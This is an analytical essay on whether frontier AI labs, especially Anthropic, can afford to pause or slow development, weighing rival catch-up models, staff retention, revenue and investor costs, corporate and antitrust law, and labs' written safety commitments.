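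A follower that doesn't need to copy catches up much faster. With the same compute as the leader and using only its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. This is less than the six-month lag because the follower now has more compute than the leader had at the same stage.

The leading American labs probably resemble this case more closely, since they all do a lot of original research with huge amounts of compute. On the same assumptions, a rival three months behind would take about 2.6 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. A six-week stop would use up roughly half the lead. Anthropic's postponement should shorten its lead by less than that, because it applies only to pretraining.

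A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's main case, the leading country stays ahead indefinitely if it puts 0.86% of its compute into capability research. The follower's research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at full speed, and the leader can match that with very little compute. If the leader cuts its capability share to 0.5% and puts 25% into safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

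This room for restraint depends almost entirely on the assumption that the follower relies on copying. If a rival had equal compute and equally good researchers, a leader that permanently cut its research share below the rival's would eventually lose the lead. So the premise that rivals will soon catch up is fairly strong between American labs and weaker for followers that rely on copying.

### Whether rivals would be more dangerous

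Carlsmith uses an example to explain why being overtaken might matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance of human extinction if your country builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if your competitor does. If your competitor will rush whatever you do, you have a reason to rush too. But if the risk would fall to 10% with neither of you rushing, you should hold back as long as your competitor does.

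Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic. He argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if the company thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly, but only 60% if another lab does.

How much a lab risks by holding back depends on how far it falls behind. Suppose a delay lowers the careful lab's chance of getting there first from 40% to 30%. With those figures, the overall chance of a good outcome falls from 68% to 66%. If the delay also lets the lab make its own AI safer, or persuades rivals to be a little more careful, the benefit could easily outweigh that two-point loss. Stopping altogether would lower the chance of a good outcome by up to eight points, which is harder to make up.

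Labs also have trouble judging how much safer they are than their rivals, because every lab has a reason to overestimate its own care. Amodei wrote in his September essay that less severe incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. And any company that takes the lead has a strong interest in keeping control of its own AI, whatever it thinks of safety in general.

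The premise is more convincing for open-weight models, because anyone can remove their safeguards. Amodei also worries about authoritarian governments getting powerful AI first. That concern is mostly about who would hold power, and it would remain even if their labs were just as careful.

Gan's model of two countries shows how a leader could make the world more dangerous by making itself safer. Without restraint, the leader's own AI has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risk from both countries together is 80%. The model gives these results for two limits that the leader might adopt while the follower keeps racing:

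| Limit on the leader | Leader's own risk, ignoring the follower | Risk from both countries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| A ceiling on risk in any month | 65% | 97% |
| Using only older models for research | 68% | 87% |

Both limits mainly slow the leader once its AI is already very capable. The follower can then catch up when its own AI is also very capable, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. The limit on research models is a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait.

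Slowing down earlier works much better. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months at the start and keeps doing safety research, the risk from both countries falls from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%, so the follower's cooperation adds very little in this scenario. If the leader instead spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, the risk is 41%.

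These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. Without that assumption, the risk is 79% rather than 7% even if both countries pause for 24 months. Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, not estimates. They also concern countries, whose gaps and resources may differ a lot from those of competing labs. I trust the point about timing more than the percentages.

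### Whether lost influence comes back

Amodei thinks Anthropic can improve the whole industry through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

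He thinks this works better for the leading company, which would be a reason not to fall behind, but he adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues from this concession that Anthropic doesn't have to lead to start a race to the top, and that leading also pushes everyone else to build superintelligence faster. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks getting the industry to copy them isn't worth speeding up the race.

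Anthropic's history is evidence that a lab can recover after holding back a model. It held back the first Claude in 2022 and let OpenAI reach consumers first. By September 2026 Karpf, who is not an admirer of the company, described it as winning the AI race. A lab that falls behind now might find recovery harder, because a rival's stronger models would help that rival pull further ahead.

Still, a leader that pauses can recover, even in a model where AI greatly speeds up research. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leading country pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly carries on and overtakes it. The leader then restarts and finishes first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to copy and its own research is slow. A lab with an equally strong rival could not expect to recover this way.

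A lab can have influence without having the best model. Carlsmith notes that a lab that drops out of the race could put more of its resources into safety research and share it with everyone.

### A pause as a signal

Some people think a lab should stop because doing so would be a large sacrifice. Suppose Anthropic halted all capability research for three months, moved everyone to safety work and let outsiders verify it. The company would be giving up far more than it does by publishing an essay, so governments would have better reason to believe its warnings. Rivals that had said they would slow down if others did would come under pressure to do so. Three months might also be too short for Chinese labs to catch up.

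The fictional *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]* imagines how investors would react if Anthropic paused. Analysts expect the company to lose 50% to 70% of its value, and the wider market reacts because nobody knows why Anthropic stopped or whether others will follow. The story illustrates how a costly pause could get the attention of people who ignore open letters, though it isn't a forecast.

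The closest real case is Claude Mythos Preview. After Anthropic restricted access to the model in April, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. Axios credited Anthropic's announcement with pushing the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. But a model that could find decades-old security flaws would have alarmed governments even if Anthropic had released it widely, so it is hard to tell how much of their response was due to the decision to withhold it.

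Opponents reply that a lab can probably send this signal only once. If it stops and nobody follows, it has given up much of its lead and will struggle to repeat the gesture. A six-week delay is easier to repeat but also easier to ignore. Outsiders may suspect a publicity stunt, especially from a company preparing to sell shares. Outside verification would reduce that suspicion, but it would not persuade a rival that disagrees about the danger.

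Fudenberg and Koh's game suggests that a signal is most likely to work when racing and pacing are both possible equilibria. Each firm's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, and a believable pause could change those expectations. If the firms think the risk is low, they will race whatever anyone signals. Carlsmith similarly argues that developers who keep telling each other that everyone will race make racing more likely, even if they would all have preferred to slow down.

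Anthropic's November delay was partly a signal to lawmakers. Amodei announced it with five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He called the company's voluntary steps "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". The timing may help, since Lotz reported that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. If Congress does pass a speed limit in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the six-week delay contributed, because lawmakers will also be thinking of the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' open letter.

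## What restraint costs in staff, revenue and legal exposure

Slowing down can hurt a lab even if no rival overtakes it. Researchers may leave, sales may fall and investors may object. The extent of these effects depends heavily on what the lab holds back. A delayed launch mostly reduces revenue, while a cut to capability research also changes researchers' jobs.

### Whether researchers leave

People who build stronger models may not want to work for a lab that has stopped. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that top researchers care about pay, but also about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to choose their technical approach. It also cited a report that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. A lab that had paused that work could hardly have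 offered her the same role.

Two firms have published figures on how well the labs keep their staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, counted how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same lab two years later. Zeki Data, a British data company, compared hires with departures among research and advanced engineering staff.

| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) |
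|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

The first set of figures comes from TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* and the second from Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) did not update the retention rates for individual labs.

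Zeki's ratios make fast-growing labs look better at keeping staff, because a lab that doubles in size makes many hires for each departure even if people leave at an ordinary rate. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If both labs grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. Anthropic still does much better, but by a factor of three rather than almost four.

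Anthropic's reputation for caution has not driven people away. But its staff have given up very little so far, because they were working on some of the strongest models in the world for a company whose shares were becoming far more valuable. The SignalFire figures and most of Zeki's also come from before the pauses of 2026, so they can't show what happens when a lab stops work.

Google DeepMind is the closest thing to an example of a lab losing staff because it held back. It made about 12 hires for each departure in the second quarter of 2023, and makes about two now. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, which may have put off researchers who had come to do open-ended science. A former engineer told Nolan that "anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," and that Google then asked them to build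 products.

But five current and former employees blamed the recent departures on other things: large cash offers from rivals, low morale, the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they go public, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. This last reason supports the claim that researchers dislike working for a lab that is behind, whether it fell behind through caution or ordinary mistakes.

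### Who has left, and why

The researchers who have resigned in public over safety thought their labs were too reckless. Jacob Coxon is a telling example because his job was to make models stronger. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) reports that he had worked at OpenAI since 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and quit four months later, partly because he feared the models he expected to train next. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that about 100 million people saw his posts.

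Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), but he stayed. People who share Coxon's fears evidently disagree about whether leaving helps, so counting resignations understates how many employees want their lab to slow down.

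Nobody seems to have resigned as publicly over too much caution, but this is weak evidence that nobody leaves for that reason. A researcher who finds a lab too slow can quietly move to a faster one, and has less reason to speak out than someone who thinks the whole industry is endangering the public.

Little is known about what happened after the autumn pauses. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped some of its training in August and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI paused again in September, and in November it lost at least two prominent researchers. Xi Yin, a theoretical physicist, left about five months after news that he was joining, saying he wanted to explore new directions. Ruochen Wang, who had led development of ChatGPT's voice feature, reportedly returned to China. *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (凤凰网, 2026) discussed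 their departures alongside OpenAI's financial pressures and the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Neither man is known to have blamed the pauses.

Anthropic announced its training delay only on 30 November, and few people change jobs within a week. Its stock market listing will also make later departures hard to interpret. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Some may leave once they can sell more because they no longer need the salary. If many resign in 2027 for this reason, their departures could be mistaken for a reaction to slower research.

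Pay complicates almost every comparison between labs. When several people left Thinking Machines in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise".

A better test would compare people inside one lab. Anthropic reassigned more than 100 technical staff in November. If they leave more often over the next year than similar colleagues whose work stayed the same, the change of work is a likely cause, since both groups have the same employer and hold similar shares in the company. The comparison would still mislead if Anthropic mostly moved volunteers, and only Anthropic has the records to check.

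### Amodei's recruitment argument

Amodei claims that responsible practices help a lab hire, which is almost the reverse of what the pessimists fear. In his November essay, he wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates and that many had joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. On this view, such practices also push rivals to copy them, as the previous section described.

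Amodei has seen far more of these decisions than any outsider, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. He also hears mostly from people who accepted offers, and new recruits have an obvious reason to tell a chief executive who cares about safety that they joined because of it. Axios quoted a source who said Amodei himself had worried about people joining for the money rather than the mission.

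Somewhat better evidence comes from 2025, when Meta made enormous offers to researchers at other labs. Amodei refused to match them because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. He said his staff were staying anyway (OODA Loop summarised the interview). Turning down a large offer is more convincing than praising an employer's values, but these employees also had Anthropic shares, which they could reasonably expect to rise in value.

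The argument gives less support for slowing down, because most responsible practices don't require a lab to fall behind. A job candidate can admire Anthropic for publishing safety research or hosting outside evaluators and still expect to work on the best model. Amodei's claim and the pessimists' claim could both be true, since researchers may prefer the more careful of two leading labs but leave it if it falls behind.

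### What a delay costs in revenue

Readers can estimate the money at stake from the accounts Anthropic published before listing on the stock market in November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, or about $184 million a day, and an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic can better afford a delay than its loss suggests. The loss includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than booking capacity years ahead. If it did less research, it might save money by letting some of those contracts lapse.

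Anthropic also had $131 billion in cash before its listing, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The listing then raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, almost all for compute, in its filing of 2 November. A week later the total was $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion was due within a year of 30 September (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). Anthropic has to pay most of this however it uses its chips, so the cost of restraint depends mainly on what else it does with them.

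A lab that delays a release immediately loses the extra sales from a model it has already paid to train. A training delay costs nothing at first, because customers keep buying the current models, but the lab loses sales later when the next model arrives late. Moving compute away from capability research also delays the next model, but the lab can earn money from that compute in the meantime if it uses it to serve customers.

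A simple calculation shows how different the amounts can be. It uses Anthropic's figures and several assumptions:

- Revenue stays at $184 million a day, and a new model adds 10% to it, or $18.4 million a day, as soon as it goes on sale.
- A six-week training delay makes the next launch four weeks late, because small experiments recover the other two weeks.
- Compute costs $70.7 billion a year, and capability research uses 66% of it.
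- The compute shift moves 10 percentage points out of capability research for six weeks. By the square-root formula from the section on compute, this slows research by about 8% and the next launch by 3.3 days.

| What the lab does for six weeks | Revenue lost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back a finished model | 42 days × $18.4 million = about $770 million | Immediately |
| Postpones its next training run | 28 days × $18.4 million = about $520 million | When the next model would have launched |
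| Moves compute to safety research | 3.3 days × $18.4 million = about $60 million | When the next model would have launched |
| Moves compute to customers | The same $60 million, but it gains about $810 million if it sells the compute at cost | Gain now, loss later |

The 10% is a guess, and the losses are proportional to it, so at 30% the release delay would cost $2.3 billion. The calculation also leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the wait and never return. This could matter a lot for Anthropic, because its existing customers have been increasing their spending very quickly.

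In a much worse case, all of Anthropic's growth depends on new models, and a six-week delay leaves it permanently six weeks behind. Revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters. At that rate, being six weeks behind would reduce revenue by about 16%, or $2.7 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. The true cost probably lies between this figure and the one in the table, since some growth comes from customers finding new uses for existing models.

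Anthropic's sales seem to depend partly on how its models compare with its rivals'. Its revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to a third of that in the next. Mowshowitz thought this was partly because its models had compared poorly with rivals' for a while. People had disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic had tried to limit the hacking skills of those Opus models, though customers may have disliked them for quite different reasons.

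### Long pauses and investors

A pause of a year or more would be much harder to afford. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year. Its annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. The company has to keep growing to pay its bills, and customers are unlikely to spend much more on ageing models while rivals sell better ones.

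*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies can't slow down because so much capital now depends on their speed. This seems right for a long stop by one lab, but too strong for a six-week delay. Chip contracts don't require a lab to train models with the chips, and some of the contracts are flexible. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) noted that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either allow termination or depend on conditions that haven't yet been met. inter.capital, an investment site, described a contract with SpaceX for $1.25 billion of computing a month until May 2029, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. Leaving it would cost $3.75 billion during the notice period, far less than the roughly $40 billion it would cost to keep the contract from autumn 2026 until it expires.

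Shareholders could lose much more than the lab does. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr (2026), *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*). They closed just above $97 on the first day (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, a 1% fall costs shareholders about $17.5 billion on paper, more than 20 times the cost of the release delay in the table. The company doesn't have to pay this money, but a lower share price makes it harder to raise capital and reduces what employees expect to gain by staying.

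### What directors owe shareholders

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary company owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Delaware courts rarely overturn a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest. A board could therefore delay a model because an accident might ruin the business. The delay would be harder to defend if the board admitted that it would permanently hurt shareholders and was only for the public's sake.

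Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the directors' duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware's statute, their decision is lawful if they were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. A six-week delay to improve security should pass that test easily.

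Shareholders can sue over the balance only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. $2 million is a very small holding in a company of Anthropic's size, so the threshold would not stop an institutional investor. The investor would still have to show that the directors failed the test, and explain why it had bought shares in a company that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

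Public benefit status allows a lab's directors to choose restraint but doesn't require them to. Anthropic has written that this status doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders. If the directors decide to go faster, members of the public can't sue them for misjudging the balance between profit and public benefit.

Ordinary shareholders also have little power to vote down a pause. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main innovation. The trust could in principle choose directors who favour slowing down, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body,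 and notes that founders and employees can together overrule it.

Investors may have expected less restraint than Anthropic's public benefit structure allows. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status might lead some of them to discount the stock, but the shares sold above their $70 to $78 range. In October, Mowshowitz read the company's filing as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, but a month later it unilaterally delayed a training run. Any shareholder who felt misled would have a claim about what the company had said rather than about its decision to delay.

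### Contracts with customers and suppliers

Customers usually buy access to existing models, so holding back an unreleased one is unlikely to breach a contract unless the lab has promised that model by a particular date. Withdrawing a model that customers already use is riskier, because they may have paid for a period of service or built products around it. Before customers start relying on a model, a lab can include in its terms a right to suspend it for safety reasons.

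Suppliers have less reason to object as long as the lab pays. Some of Anthropic's strategic partners own shares, but most of those shares are non-voting. Their influence comes from their contracts and the lab's need to do business with them again.

### Why antitrust law favours acting alone

Anthropic can postpone a training run on its own, but if it agreed with OpenAI and Google that all three would postpone one, the companies could be breaking the law.

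Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A lab that pauses alone has made no agreement. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) therefore sees little legal concern when each lab decides for itself, even under public pressure. Section 2 covers single companies, but it targets monopolists who shut out their rivals, and a lab that slows down gives its rivals more room to compete.

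Courts would treat a joint pause very differently from a unilateral one, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less. Courts ordinarily condemn such agreements as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. Even if a court did weigh the reasons, safety might not count. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

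Felstead points out that verification and penalties make a joint pause more likely to hold but also legally riskier, because they are clearer evidence of an agreement. Labs could instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor, who would run tests and trigger the pauses. This would be easier to defend, though one lab's failed test could still stop another lab's work. Labs that lost a case could owe three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

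The possibility of a lawsuit alone may discourage labs from cooperating. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors more generally.

It is harder to tell whether a lab is acting alone when it pauses in the hope that others will follow. Companies may lawfully copy a competitor's public decision, but matching announcements after private talks could look like an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission has also pursued companies just for inviting a competitor to collude, as it did with the truck rental company U-Haul in 2010. Anthropic's public offer to slow down if others verifiably did so is very different from a private proposal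 to raise prices. Still, a lab that wants its pause to influence rivals would be safer announcing it publicly, with its own reasons, than discussing dates with them first.

A law requiring every frontier lab to stop at the same danger threshold would largely remove the antitrust risk of pausing together, since obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy. Without such a law, that risk gives a lab a reason to prefer pausing alone, which Felstead thinks would achieve little.

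## Written promises and the conditions attached to them

A lab that can't safely agree on a pause with its rivals can still publish its own promise. Most leading labs have done this in charters and safety policies. The promises differ mainly in what has to happen before the lab must act.

A lab worried about models that can do AI research without human help could promise unconditionally to train no new frontier model before March. Anyone who learned that a training run began in February would then know that the lab had broken its promise. But the lab might wait for no good reason, and few people would believe an unconditional promise that lasted for years, because the lab would be tempted to drop it once a rival pulled ahead.

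The lab could instead promise to stop training if a model can do a researcher's job and the lab can't yet protect that model from theft. A promise triggered by a capability or risk puts little burden on the lab until the danger appears. But it is less credible, because the lab usually runs the tests and judges the results itself.

The lab could instead promise to stop for as long as every other leading lab does. Rivals can easily believe this promise because it doesn't require the lab to fall behind. But it provides less safety, because a single careless competitor can release the lab from it, even though that competitor has made the situation more dangerous.

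### OpenAI's charter

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions.

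Few companies have promised anything so drastic, but OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify. A lab that has just fallen behind has an incentive to find fault with the leader's values. By September 2026 Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race, yet OpenAI isn't known to have considered stepping aside for it. The charter also leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and an agreement to stop competing could raise the antitrust problem described in the previous section.

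### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used capability triggers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI governance, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy has changed many times since:

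| Version | Took effect | Main change to Anthropic's promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards weren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept that promise, but replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model is far enough from each threshold |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to cover sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of rivals, and added promises that depend on them |
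| 3.1 | April 2026 | Stated that it remained free to pause in any circumstances |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Specified that steady or slowing overall progress doesn't cross its AI research threshold |

Some of the earlier changes brought the policy closer to what the company was already doing. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. It narrowed the security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it sold under that standard. Each change had a sensible explanation, but a promise is weaker if the company can revise it whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient.

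The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still justifies it by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

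This is a fairly good argument against promising to stop indefinitely, but a weaker one against promising a short pause, because a lab that stops for six weeks doesn't usually lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic could have kept its promise unconditional and limited the length of the pause.

The change was also less abrupt than Anthropic's account suggests. In a footnote to the 2024 version, Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have had to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act.

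The July version has three promises that depend on competitors:

| What Anthropic must believe | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
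| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" corresponds to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A lab crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A lab also crosses it if the speed of AI progress has doubled, or the lab expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic wrote that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

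On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that, according to a document from the previous day, Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met it, though Anthropic was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a particular model.

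Meeting the threshold didn't by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic would also have needed clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model. That evidence is hard to get if the leading American labs are as close together as Amodei believes. Anthropic also couldn't easily show that every competitor had contained the risk, because OpenAI had described full safety cases in September as something to work towards. The policy therefore commits Anthropic to the least when several labs are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for.

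Twenty days later, Anthropic postponed a training run anyway, and Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. Outsiders relying on the written policy would not have predicted it. They would have needed to know what Anthropic's leaders were thinking, and leaders can change their minds or leave.

### Similar clauses at other labs

OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

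Under its clause, OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals. OpenAI's approach is therefore safer when nobody knows what rivals are doing. But its clause covers safeguards and gives little indication of when the company would stop training.

If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3's hacking skills and weak safeguards, the condition in OpenAI's clause may already be met. OpenAI isn't known to have loosened anything in response. It was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, so it may change or drop the 2025 clause.

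Google DeepMind set a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them.

Meta's framework from the same month has no explicit clause of this kind, but its thresholds have a similar effect. They depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, so Meta's model may fall below them if a rival's model already makes the attack possible. xAI's August 2025 framework doesn't appear to have a clause about rivals either, though it lets xAI release a risky model if the company expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

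### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight. None of these promises depended on what their rivals did. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the controls must cover both training and deployment, and that companies should ensure their models don't break into other systems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

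President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On 3 December, the companies and the White House's AI task force set deadlines for the accord's four main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted a report that the companies must hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether each company has met at least the first deadline.

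The companies made no promise in the accord about when they will train their next models, how much compute they will use for capability research, or how long they will wait before using a new model to build its successor. An auditor might find a fault that takes weeks to fix, but the company hasn't agreed to stop training in the meantime. A lab could therefore pass every audit while doubling its rate of progress. In Gan's model of three competing labs, a common limit on research, which the accord lacks, would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69.

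The companies also have a lot of control over what the auditors examine. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the accord lets AI developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

### What makes a promise costly to break

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged more than that every eight minutes, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

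A lab can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore lets a lab withdraw a promise fairly easily if it does so openly, while making it risky to break one secretly. The law might not cover every important model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer.

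Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. Karpf cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's argument that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. A false claim about privacy or a product's safeguards is a natural target. It would be harder to show that a broken promise about training speed had misled customers, because few people choose a chatbot based on when its developer will start training the next model.

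Investor law makes a company that sells shares to the public liable for important false statements in its registration statement, even if it made them by mistake, which gives labs a strong reason to be careful. By November, Anthropic had gone further in its filings than in the August risk report that METR had questioned. It warned investors first that it might soon meet its AI research threshold, and then that it had.

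But investor law protects people who lose money on their shares, and shareholders rarely lose money because a lab failed to slow down, unless an accident follows. A promise that the company made sincerely and later withdrew also isn't usually a false statement.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can't veto the policy, though it can generally elect most of the board. The policy's promises therefore constrain Anthropic's managers more than its directors.

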